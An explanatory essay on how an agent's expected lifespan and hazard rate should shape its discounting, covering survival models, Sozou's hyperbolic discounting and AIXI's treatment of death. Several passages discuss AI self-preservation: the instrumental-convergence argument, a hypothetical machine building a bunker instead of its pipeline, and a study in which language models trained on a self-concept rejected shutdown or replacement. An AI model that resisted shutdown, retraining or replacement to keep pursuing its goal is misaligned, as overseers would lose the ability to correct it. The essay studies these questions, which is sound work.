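# How an agent's expected lifespan should shape its discounting and its procrastination

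## The question and the terms it needs

How long an agent expects to exist affects how it should weigh the present against the future. An agent here is anything that has goals and chooses the actions it believes will serve them: a person, a firm, perhaps an animal, and increasingly a piece of software. The sooner an agent expects to stop existing, the more reason it has to take what it can get now instead of waiting for something better. Economists have studied this trade-off in people since the nineteenth century. It now arises for machines too, because an AI system has no natural lifespan. Its operators might delete it next week or keep it running for centuries.

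A hypothetical machine's only purpose is to supply a town with water. It has enough parts either to repair a well today or to build a pipeline, which would take three years and be worth as much to the town as ten wells. If the machine has about a one in 365 chance of being destroyed each day, it expects to last one year and has roughly a 5% chance of finishing the pipeline. A 5% chance of ten wells is worth half a well on average, so the machine should repair the well. If it expects to last ten thousand years instead, it will almost certainly finish the pipeline, so the pipeline is by far the better choice.

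So far, a longer life has made for a better worker, but a machine with ten thousand years ahead of it could also put off the pipeline to spend thirty years building a pipe factory, or put off the factory to spend a century on research into factories. The reasoning that made the pipeline a better choice than the well may also make each larger preparation a better choice than the smaller one, while the town still has no water. The machine could also spend its time on armour, spare parts and a bunker, since all its plans depend on its survival. Would long-lived AI systems put off the work they were built for in order to stay in existence?

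### Measuring a lifespan

The *hazard rate* (λ, lambda) is the chance per unit of time that the agent ends, given that it has lasted so far. If a café's staff break one in fifty of its drinking glasses every week, and old glasses break no more easily than new ones, each glass has a hazard rate of 2% a week. *Survival probability* is the chance that the agent still exists at a given future time. A glass bought today has about a 35% chance of surviving a year. *Expected lifespan* is the average time the agent will last. With a constant hazard rate it equals 1/λ, which is fifty weeks for the glass.

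Averages of this kind can mislead, because half the glasses break within about thirty-five weeks and a few long-lasting ones pull the average up to fifty. The glasses don't wear out, so one that has already survived fifty weeks will last another fifty on average. Likewise, however long the water machine has run, its expected remaining life is the same as on its first day, so it never reaches an age at which time is running short. But an adult human's hazard rate rises with age, which gives a human life something closer to a deadline.

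The other basic terms describe how an agent weighs time. *Pure time preference* (ρ, rho) means valuing a payoff less only because it comes later, apart from any risk of losing it. A child who would rather have a biscuit now than a certain one tomorrow shows pure time preference. The *discount factor* (γ, gamma) is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one step later, relative to the same payoff now. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the example of a guaranteed $9. If γ is 0.9 a year, then $9 a year from now is worth $8.10 today, and $9 two years from now is worth $7.29.

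An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead payoffs still affect its choices. A tenant with a one-year lease will paint the bedroom but won't plant an apple tree. Payoffs usually lose their influence gradually rather than at a sharp cutoff. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 a year, a payoff fifty years away keeps about half a percent of its weight, which is too little to change most decisions.

A long expected lifespan therefore does not guarantee a long planning horizon. Designers could build a machine that lasts ten thousand years and cares about almost nothing beyond the next few decades. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly allows that even a superintelligence without rivals might not invest in developing a useful technology if its discount rate were very high.

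### Three reasons to value later payoffs less

Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year. Ahmed (2018) goes through the ordinary explanations in *Rationality and Future Discounting*. You could invest the money. You may be richer next year, so an extra $100 will matter less. And you might die before then, or the authorities might impose currency controls.

Interest and rising wealth are reasons to discount money, so they don't apply when the payoff is well-being or water for a town. The risk of mishaps still applies. Ahmed's two examples are currency controls, which spoil the payoff but leave the agent alive, and death, which may leave the payoff intact with nobody to collect it. This difference matters when we consider an agent's lifespan. Pure time preference is separate from both risks, and Ahmed offers a test for it. Suppose you are certain that the later good will arrive,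 that it will be worth just as much to you then, and that you will be alive to have it. If you still prefer the earlier good, risk can't explain your preference.

That leaves three reasons to discount: the payoff may disappear, the agent may not survive to receive it, and the agent may simply prefer to have things sooner. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic research, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for all such reasons and "time preference" only for the last. They object that the standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, combines every motive into a single discount rate. For a long-lived machine, that rate would hide which reasons apply, and a longer life weakens only the worry that the agent won't survive. The water machine might still hurry because the well is about to collapse, or because its designers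 made it prefer early results. The machine can also make its own survival more likely by looking after itself, but that would not keep the well from collapsing.

Philosophers dispute whether pure time preference is ever rational. Ahmed reports that Plato thought people with this preference confuse what is far away with what is small. Derek Parfit defended it on the grounds that memories, beliefs and character fade over the years, so a person has fewer ties to the self who will enjoy a distant payoff and may reasonably care less about that payoff. Ahmed replies that caring in proportion to those ties would lead people to make trades that leave them worse off on some days and better off on none. Parfit's defence would in any case hardly apply to a machine whose memory and character stayed fixed.

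The link between danger and impatience goes back to the Scottish economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save more. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote, in a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote. Rae added that the same people who spent lavishly in the West Indies or New Orleans lived economically once they moved to healthy parts of Europe. This comparison is more informative because it follows the same people as the hazard changes, but it is still anecdotal. Moving to Europe also changes a person's neighbours, prices and habits, and Rae had to make an exception for those who took up extravagant fashions.

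Rae also saw that people with short lives can still care about the future, since they save for their children. An agent loses a payoff by dying only if the payoff depends on its survival. A finished pipeline keeps supplying a town after the machine that built it is gone, but one that is only two-thirds built when the machine breaks down may supply nobody.

### When waiting helps, and when a goal is finished

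Psychologists separate sensible delay from procrastination. *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination* gives an example of sensible delay: leaving the lawn until tomorrow because it is raining today. A person who procrastinates also voluntarily puts off something important, but expects to be worse off for it. *Procrastination, depression and anxiety symptoms in university students* counts delay as strategic when other tasks matter more or when the person needs more resources to do the task.

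*Deferral* is waiting that serves the agent's goal, and *procrastination* is waiting that leaves the agent worse off, both by the agent's own reckoning. The psychologists' accounts of procrastination often include discomfort, which a machine may not feel, but a machine's waiting can still be judged by its own standard. The three years spent on the pipeline are deferral, and would be even if the townspeople hated the wait, so long as the machine's goal was the total amount of water.

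Writers on AI do not always distinguish procrastination from deferral. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, considers several agents that must together perform a costly action a set number of times before a deadline. Each tries to contribute as little as possible while still getting the task done. The paper finds that agents tend to delay their share. Each agent gains by the delay, so it counts as deferral in the sense used here.

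A harder case is an agent that never acts because each time it judges that postponing makes sense. Whether a rational agent can end up in this position depends partly on what kind of goal it has.

A *one-off goal* is met by a single success. An *accumulating goal* is met more fully the longer the agent works at it. Bostrom's examples are a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and a machine whose goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely. The first machine is done once it has counted every grain, but the second can always use another year because pi has no last digit.

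A little doubt can turn a one-off goal into endless work. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be wholly certain that it counted right or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks, and then checks the checking. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if testing uses up nothing it cares about and nothing else would serve its goal better. If it lost something it cared about with each test, it would at some point find the next one not worth running.

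### Why an agent might protect itself

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a terminal goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people have good reason to do but nobody would say they have a drive to do.

Survival can be an instrumental goal in the same way. If an agent's terminal goal extends into the future, then in many possible futures the agent could do something to make success more likely if it still existed, so it has a reason to survive. The agent need not fear death or enjoy life. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The water machine may place no value on its own existence and still guard it carefully for three years, because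 it can't lay pipe if it is wrecked.

Bostrom claims only that agents would value their survival "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He adds that a software agent able to copy itself or move to other hardware has little need to protect any particular copy. It needs only something that will keep pursuing its goal. The expected lifespan that matters for such an agent is therefore how long the pursuit will last, which could be centuries, even if individual machines are replaced along the way.

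The usual objection to the argument is that it moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with most things a person might want, yet few people try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to them. Thorstad makes the same point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with the example of robbing a bank. The money would be useful, but most people also care about fairness and about other people. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad applies this to survival. An agent may have several terminal goals, including respect for what humans want, and surviving might serve one goal while damaging another. Nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each.

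Gallow also tried to calculate how often an agent would favour its own survival, using an imaginary superintelligent agent named Sia. Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a random number to every way the world could turn out, then works out which acts those desires favour. Sia is somewhat biased towards keeping her present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later on. But the odds that she picks the option that promotes her survival are no better than even. Tarsney, who also works with randomly generated goals, is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. Being alive gives an agent at least some power to pursue its goals. But the claim is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because without knowing the agent's goals one frequently cannot say which of its options gives it more power.

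If a desire is picked at random from all possible desires, it is as likely to favour a world without Sia as a world with her. But people build AI systems to do jobs, and a system generally has to be running to do its job. Gallow concedes that a system trained for a task may well come to want to do that task, but sets the point aside. We can therefore infer little from the even odds about a system like the water machine. Thorstad's objection does apply to that machine, because its designers could give it other goals that outweigh self-preservation.

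Securing its survival also takes an agent time, and whether that time is well spent depends largely on the kind of goal it has. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any hour she spent making herself safer or smarter would delay the milk, and once she delivers it, her survival no longer serves her goal. By contrast, the machine that calculates pi can always use more time, so giving up a year of calculation to gain a thousand is well worth it.

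### Two expectations about a long life

Rae's frugal Europeans suggest one view, that long life makes agents patient and productive. On this view, a long-lived agent does not fear dying before it sees the benefits of its efforts, so it saves, builds and takes on work that would not be worthwhile for a short-lived agent.

The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl wrote, "If we were immortal, we could legitimately postpone every action forever." In *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, Trisel (2015) finds this overstated. Trisel grants that an immortal could put off writing a novel indefinitely. But an immortal in agony in a wrecked car would want help at once, and one who hoped to see a crumbling landmark would have to go before it fell. People also don't need death to motivate them to work; Einstein, for example, attributed his own efforts to a longing to understand nature.

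These are good replies for people, but they rely on pain, on chances that disappear and on the pleasure of the work itself. A machine might have none of these, so Frankl's description may fit some possible machines better than it fits people. For example, if the town's need for water will be just as great in a thousand years, and the machine's goal gives no extra credit for meeting it early, Trisel's list gives the machine no reason to start.

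The two expectations are hard to tell apart at first, because under both, a long-lived agent begins by preparing and the water machine has delivered nothing after two years. They differ on whether the preparation ever ends, and on how much of it goes into the pipeline and how much into the bunker.

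## How a known risk of death becomes a discount rate

A machine with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has a 98% chance of lasting one year, about a 96% chance of lasting two, and about a 55% chance of lasting thirty. Suppose it will receive 100 units of something it wants in thirty years, but only if it is still running. On average, that promise is worth about 55 units to it today. The risk of breaking down makes later payoffs worth less even if the machine doesn't mind waiting.

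### From hazard rate to discount factor

Let s(t) stand for the survival probability at time t. With a constant hazard rate λ, the agent loses the same fraction of its remaining survival probability in every short stretch of time:

ds/dt = −λ s(t)

The agent is certain to be alive at the start, so s(0) = 1 and the solution is s(t) = e^(−λt). In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show that if an agent cares only about its average payoff and must be alive to collect, a reward r due at time t is worth s(t) × r now. The agent therefore discounts exponentially, at a rate equal to its hazard rate λ.

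For the machine above, a promise of 100 units in thirty years is worth 100 × e^(−0.02 × 30), or about 55 units now. If its hazard rate were 0.01% a year, which means an expected lifespan of ten thousand years, the same promise would be worth 99.7. The machine should therefore choose 60 units now over 100 in thirty years if its hazard rate is 2%, but wait for the 100 if the rate is 0.01%.

The same arithmetic appears in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for what it does. Designers usually multiply a reward by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Setting γ^t equal to e^(−λt) gives γ = e^(−λ), so γ can be read as the chance that the agent lasts another step. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a hazard of about 1% a step and an expected lifespan of about a hundred steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes replacing the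 discounting with a final state that the agent may fall into at any step and can never leave. If that state gives no reward, the same behaviour is best in both versions.

We therefore can't tell whether an agent is in danger from its preference for early rewards. Designers often choose γ for technical reasons, such as keeping the learning process stable, and an agent with γ set to 0.99 may act as though it had an expected lifespan of a hundred steps even when it is safe. An agent that discounts because of a real danger can lower its discount rate by protecting itself, but protection won't change a γ that its designers fixed.

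A risk to the payoff affects discounting in the same way as a risk to the agent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives two examples, an animal whose food store may be raided and a lender whose debtor may default. If the risks to the agent and the payoff are independent, their rates add. If a machine has a 2% yearly risk of failure and is waiting for water from a well with a 1% yearly risk of collapse, it should discount that water at 3% a year.

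### Adding impatience

The economist Menahem Yaari brought survival into the theory of saving in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). In *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, Bommier (2007) writes Yaari's expected lifetime utility as

∫ s(t) α(t) u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is what the person consumes at time t, and u(c(t)) is the satisfaction it brings. The weight α(t) reflects pure time preference, and s(t) is the survival probability. If the hazard rate λ and the rate of pure time preference ρ are both constant, the two weights multiply to e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(λ+ρ)t), so the total discount rate is λ + ρ.

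A long life therefore does little to make an impatient agent value distant rewards more. With a ρ of 3% a year, 100 units due in thirty years are worth about 22 to the machine with the 2% hazard, about 41 to the machine with the 0.01% hazard, and still about 41 to a machine that could never break down.

In Yaari's model, mortality also explains little of human impatience, at least for young adults in rich countries. Bommier supposes that thirty-year-old Americans discounted the future at 4% a year in 1937. The fall in death rates by 2000 would have lowered that rate only to about 3.7%.

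### What insurance can and cannot cancel

*On Uncertain Lifetimes* (Barro and Friedman, 1977) shows that people who might die soon need not spend sooner if they can buy fair annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives.

Suppose a woman has 100 units of wealth and a 50% chance of living to a second period. There is no interest, she has no heirs, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction. Without an annuity, she should spend 67 units now and save 33 for later. With an annuity, she happens to set aside the same 33, but the insurer can pay her 67 if she survives because half the buyers won't. She then spends 67 in both periods. Her chance of dying halves the value she places on later spending, but it also halves the price of that spending when she buys it through an annuity, so the two effects cancel.

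Without annuities, the risk of death raises the discount rate to ρ plus the death rate, as *On the Anatomy of Medical Progress Within an Overlapping Generations Economy* notes. This is the usual situation. Yaari's model implies that people with nobody to leave money to should put all their wealth into annuities, yet the private annuity market is small. Economists call this the annuity puzzle, and *What matters in the annuitization decision?* lists several proposed explanations, including the wish to leave bequests and poor financial knowledge.

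Annuities work because the money left by people who die goes to the survivors, but an insurer can't pass on a half-learned skill or a half-built pipeline. In Barro and Friedman's model, expected lifespan matters again, even with full insurance, once people can pay for training early in life. A person should keep buying training until the yearly return on the last unit equals its cost divided by the number of years they expect to live. That return is a tenth of the cost for someone who expects ten more years, and a ten-thousandth for someone who expects ten thousand.

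### Bommier's objection

Yaari's model adds up satisfaction year by year, so it can't represent caution about how a whole life turns out. For example, suppose one coin toss gives you either a good youth and a bad old age or the reverse, while another gives you a life that is either good throughout or bad throughout. Without time preference, the two tosses are equally good in Yaari's model. A cautious person would choose the first, because it rules out a wholly bad life.

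Bommier argues that this matters for death in particular, since death affects every later year. A person who may die young can enjoy more early on to avoid a life that is both short and unsatisfying. Suppose she will get 10 units of satisfaction in the first half of her life and another 10 in the second half, which she has a 50% chance of reaching. She can add 1 unit to the first half or 2 to the second. The average gain is the same, so she is indifferent in Yaari's model without time preference. But if she judges a life by the square root of its total satisfaction, so that extra satisfaction counts for less in a life that is already good, the early unit gives an average score of 3.95 and the later two give 3.93. She therefore chooses the early unit even though she has no pure time preference.

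Bommier proves that such a person's discount rate is always higher than her hazard rate if she finds life worth living. Her discount rate also depends on risks far in the future. Lower death rates in old age make a thirty-year-old more impatient, because she would now lose more by dying early. Starting from the same 4% in 1937, the discount rate in this model falls by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points by 1960, about seven times as much as in Yaari's. In one version of the model, it then rises slightly until 2000, even though people were living longer.

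Both models can fit the same saving behaviour as long as everyone faces the same death rates, so ordinary data on saving can't show which is right for people. Yaari's model fits most reinforcement-learning agents, because designers define their objective as a sum of rewards. But a designer could build an agent that was averse to risk in its total reward, and it would hurry more than its hazard rate alone would imply.

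### Equal lifespans, different deadlines

Hazard rates are rarely constant, so the discount rate at each moment (leaving out ρ) is the hazard rate at that moment. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculate how long Swiss people would live if their yearly risk of death stopped changing at a given age. If the risk stayed at the level of a thirty-year-old, half would live past 1,759 years. At the level of an eight-year-old, the safest age, half would live past 10,395, and at the level of a 110-year-old, half would die within about a year.

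The thirty-year-old's hazard is roughly 0.04% a year, which gives little reason to hurry, but it climbs steeply afterwards. For other things the hazard falls with age, as when a new machine has hidden defects that mostly show up early. Some agents have a fixed lifespan that they know in advance. The table compares four agents that each have an expected lifespan of fifty years. It shows the present value of 100 units that each agent will receive only if it still exists.

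| Risk of ending | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2% a year | 82 | 55 | 14 | 2 |
| Rising in proportion to age | 97 | 75 | 4 | 0 |
| Falling with the square root of age | 53 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| None until year 50, then certain | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the falling hazard is the most impatient over ten years and the most patient over two hundred. Knowing only that an agent expects to last fifty years tells you little about which plans it should make. (An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate may also discount at a falling rate, even if the true hazard is constant.)

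As Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent in the last row should weight every year of its life equally and give no weight to the years after its death. In its forty-ninth year it has no reason to begin a two-year project for its own later benefit, whereas the agent with the constant hazard never reaches such a point.

Hutter adds that designers seldom know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long people keep it running often depends on how well it works. The hazard then depends on what the agent does. A water machine that has produced nothing after two years of laying pipe may have made its shutdown more likely, so it has a reason to repair a well or two along the way.

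### Which ending counts for an AI

People usually agree on when a person has died, but an AI system can stop in several ways, and only some of them matter to its plans. When calculating a discount rate, we count an event as an ending if it stops the agent from getting or producing what it cares about.

Training often consists of *episodes*, such as single games, after which the system starts over. If a system cares only about its reward within the current episode, its planning horizon ends with the last move of the game, even if the same software goes on playing for years. A system that cares about something outside the game may lose nothing when the episode ends.

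A shutdown amounts to a pause if the operators later restart the system with its memory and goal intact, though even a pause matters if the task can't wait. Replacement need not end progress towards the goal either. Developers already retire old models in favour of new ones, and a successor with the same goal may serve it better.

Judged by an agent's present goal, retraining may be as final as scrapping the agent. If engineers change the water machine's goal to making cement, the machine keeps running, but it no longer works to supply the town with water.

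A calculation supports Bostrom's point that an agent with copies has little need to protect any one of them. Suppose ten copies work towards the same goal, each with an independent hazard of 2% a year. The chance that at least one is still running after thirty years is above 99.9%, compared with 55% for a single machine. But if one decision by their owner would delete them all, the copies give little protection, and the agent should base its discount rate on the hazard of that decision.

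What an AI system treats as its own ending may depend on how people have trained it to describe itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five language models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it meant the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the running process, the whole family of models, the goal or the preferences. None of the statements expressed a wish to survive. They then asked the models to approve or reject various changes.

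Models became more likely to reject the change that would end whatever they had learned to call "I". The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for models identifying with their weights and 52 points for those identifying with the running process, but only 8 points for those identifying with their goal. Models identifying with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical system would take over, but in only 18% when the replacement was unrelated. Models identifying with the running process mostly refused in both cases.

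The models were answering hypothetical questions, and the researchers had deliberately trained them to describe themselves in these ways, so the results don't show how an ordinary model would act under a real threat. They do suggest that two systems with the same hardware and operators could have different effective lifespans if only one of them regards a backup as itself.

None of this settles which ending matters morally. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two systems might share a functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Losing one could then be serious even if it barely affected their shared goal.

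### Payoffs that do not need the agent

A machine building a water pipeline for a town it cares about should apply its own survival probability only to the years of building, because the finished pipeline can outlast it. Suppose the machine has a hazard rate of 2% a year and needs three years to build the pipeline, which will then supply the town for a century without further help. The machine has about a 94% chance of surviving that long, so the project is worth about 94 years of water on average. If it wrongly discounted each later year by its own chance of surviving until then, it would value the project at only 41 years of water and might give it up for something worse.

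The second calculation would be right for a machine that had to maintain the pipe every year, or for one that wanted a reward signal each time the water flowed, since it would have to exist to receive the signal. Two machines that do the same work can therefore have very different reasons to stay alive.

The general rule needs one more quantity. Let r be the value of what happens if the agent is alive at some future time, d the value of what happens if it is dead, and s its survival probability. The average is

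s × r + (1 − s) × d = d + s × (r − d)

Survival probability multiplies only the difference that being alive makes. The simple discounting at the start of this section assumes d is zero. Suppose instead that the town would get 100 units of water with the machine and 80 without it, because other machines would do most of the work. With a 55% chance of survival, the expected amount is 80 + 0.55 × 20 = 91 units, not 55. The machine also has much less to gain by protecting itself.

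### When death is worth zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show how much can depend on d. They study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

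The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 100%. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent observes and does nothing. They prove that the agent will behave exactly as if death were a state in which it received zero reward forever. The zero follows from how the agent adds up its rewards, so nobody has to program in a view of death.

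If the agent knows its environment and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as some other action offers a positive total. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, it can gain nothing by staying alive. When all the rewards are negative, the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

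Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which course of action is best, because they all lose equally. But when an agent can die, a longer life contains more rewards and so loses more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. At each step, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1, or a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing it before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent should take the risk.

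The reversal happens because the reward for being dead stays at zero while all the other rewards fall. If the designers also lowered the reward for being dead by the same amount, the agent's choices would stay the same. Self-preservation in such an agent therefore depends both on how long it could live and on how its designers score death relative to life. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this for safety by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

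Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability stands for death. It could equally mean that some of the agent's hypotheses make no prediction about what comes next. They explore a rule under which the agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict. If the lowest possible reward is zero, this gives the same results as treating the gap as death. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst case is a long future at −1, so the agent would have no reason to seek out the gap. The attraction to death thus depends on reading the gap as death, an interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument for. The point about d still holds, since anyone who does read the gap that way has to decide what a life that ends is worth.

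### Surviving as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step shrinks towards zero the longer it survives, whatever the true risk.

Suppose an agent initially thinks its world is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After surviving twenty steps, it should put the chance that its world is dangerous at about 11%, and its chance of dying at the next step at about 1%. This reasoning is sound because survival is more likely in a safe world. But if the world is dangerous, the true risk is still 10%, and the agent could have observed its error only by dying.

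The agent learns only about the way it has been living. If it has always stayed away from a cliff edge, its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, and it may still believe that the fall would kill it. It expects to live indefinitely while still thinking that it could die. As it aged, such an agent would discount the future less and less and take on longer and longer projects, even though the world had not become any safer.

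## How discounting changes when the risk of death is unknown

A new machine will rarely know its exact hazard rate. Its best guess may be 2% a year, but it could be well built and face a risk of 0.1%, or badly built and face one of 10%. Given this uncertainty, it should give the distant future more weight than it would if it knew its hazard rate was 2%.

### Averaging over possible hazards

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how an agent should discount when its hazard rate is constant but unknown. The agent starts with a *prior*, which is its belief about λ before it has any evidence. Sozou used an exponential prior with mean k:

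p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

Low hazards are the most likely under this prior, but high ones are possible. If k is 2% a year, the prior gives a 39% chance that the machine's hazard is below 1% a year and a 14% chance that it is above 4%.

If the machine knew λ, its chance of lasting t years would be e^(−λt). Since it doesn't, it averages this chance over every possible λ, giving each one its probability as a weight:

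s(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Over that range the integral of e^(−λc) is 1/c, so

s(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This curve is a hyperbola, which gives *hyperbolic discounting* its name. The term covers any discounting whose rate falls as the delay grows. Here the rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt), which is 2% a year at first, 1.25% after thirty years and 0.4% after two hundred.

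Suppose the machine will receive 100 units in thirty years if it is still running. The promise is worth 62.5 units if the machine has Sozou's prior and 55 if it knows its hazard is 2% a year. If the payoff is two hundred years away, the values are 20 and 1.8.

A simpler case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the annual hazard is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. The machine's chance of lasting thirty years is 74% at the 1% hazard and 41% at 3%, so both possibilities matter to the average. Its chance of lasting two hundred years is 14% at 1% and only 0.25% at 3%. Nearly all of its chance of collecting a payoff that far away comes from the 1% case, so it should discount the years around that date at close to 1%. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, makes the same point about a promised payment. A deal that has survived eighty months probably had a low risk of default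 all along, so it will probably last to a hundred.

The table shows what 100 units are worth to four machines that must survive to collect them. All four have an average hazard of 2% and differ only in how sure they are of it. The third row uses a formula for evenly spread beliefs about the hazard, which Fedus and colleagues take from Sozou.

| Belief about the yearly hazard | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 200 years |
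|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 82 | 55 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Either 1% or 3% | 82 | 57 | 21 | 6.9 |
| Anything from 0% to 4%, all equally likely | 82 | 58 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Sozou's prior with a mean of 2% | 83 | 62.5 | 33 | 20 |

Over ten years the machines hardly differ. Over two hundred, a machine's discounting depends almost entirely on how much probability it gives to hazards near zero. It will struggle to check that probability, because telling a hazard of 0.1% a year from one of 0.01% takes records covering thousands of machine-years. Sozou's discount rate falls towards zero only because his prior allows hazards of nearly zero. If the machine knew that floods alone destroy one machine in a hundred every year, its discount rate could never fall below about 1% a year.

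A machine with Sozou's prior has only an even chance of lasting fifty years, yet its expected lifespan is infinite, because hazards near zero add such long lifespans to the average. If a prize started at nothing and grew by a fixed amount every year, this machine would have no best time to claim it, whereas a machine that knew its hazard was 2% a year should claim it after fifty years.

### Growing more patient by surviving

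A machine that keeps running also learns about its hazard. Surviving T years is more likely if λ is low, so the machine should multiply its belief in each λ by e^(−λT). The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + T)), which is another exponential belief with a smaller mean:

expected hazard after T years = k/(1 + kT)

An expected hazard that starts at 2% falls to about 0.67% after 100 years and below 0.1% after 1,000. The machine's median remaining life is always 50 years plus its current age, so a machine that has run for 100 years has an even chance of running for another 150.

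The machine should therefore become more patient with age. On its first day, it should choose 70 units now over 100 units in thirty years, because the later payoff is worth 62.5 units. If it gets the same offer after a century, it should wait, because its chance of lasting another thirty years is 83%, which makes the later payoff worth about 83 units.

Like AIXI, though, a machine can survive by luck and underestimate the danger. Suppose every machine of this design has a true hazard of 2%. About 14% of them will last a century, and each of these will estimate its hazard at about 0.67%. Each survivor will then turn down 70 units for a promise really worth 55.

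The machine could correct the error by looking at other machines. Suppose nine identical machines started work on the same day and lasted thirty years on average. Together, the ten have run for 370 years and suffered nine failures. With Sozou's prior, the expected hazard is one plus the number of failures, divided by 1/k plus the total number of years:

(1 + 9) / (50 + 370) = 2.4%

The survivor would estimate a hazard of 0.67% from its own century of survival, but the full record suggests a hazard slightly higher than the survivor's original guess. This assumes that all the machines share the same hazard rate. If the survivor had a better casing than the rest, their failures would be weaker evidence about its own hazard.

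### Why the machine keeps to its plan

People also tend to discount hyperbolically. Economists have usually considered this irrational, because someone who discounts this way may make a plan and later abandon it. The machine keeps to its plans. Suppose that on its first day it must choose between 70 units in year 100 and 100 units in year 130. Its chances of lasting that long are 33% and 28%, so the options are worth 23 and 28 units, and it plans to wait for the larger payoff. If it reaches year 100, it values the larger payoff at 83 and still waits. An agent that still used a k of 2% in year 100, as if it were new, would value the larger payoff at 62.5 and take the 70.

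Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a general version of this result. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly will keep to its plans if and only if its rate of pure time preference ρ is constant, however its hazard changes over time. When ρ is constant, the agent is less impatient about later delays exactly when the expected hazard falls.

Halevy gives an extreme example in which some promises are empty and the rest are certain. If one in ten is empty, a promise of $105 next week is worth $94.50 on average, so you should take $100 now instead. If the choice is between $100 in a year and $105 a week after that, both payments carry the same risk, so you should choose the $105. When the year is up and the $100 is available, you know that the promise was genuine, and you can safely wait another week as planned.

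So we can't tell whether people are time-inconsistent just by asking them to choose between near and distant rewards. Halevy notes that every such experiment he knew of took place at a single point in time. In such an experiment, someone who breaks plans and someone who trusts promises that have lasted a year might give the same answers. Sozou's theory can explain those answers, but not why anyone would later abandon a plan without learning anything new.

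In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between imaginary sums of money, and then to say how sure they were that they would receive a payment due in anything from a week to 25 years. The students' confidence fell along a hyperbola, as Sozou assumed, and those who lost confidence faster also discounted more. But Takahashi and colleagues conclude that perceived risk does not account for the discounting, because how heavily each student marked down a reward for a given amount of doubt was not significantly correlated with how much the student discounted. This is weak evidence against Sozou. If all the students had valued rewards at exactly their perceived probability, the markdown for a given amount of doubt would have been the same for everyone, so it could not have correlated with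 discounting.

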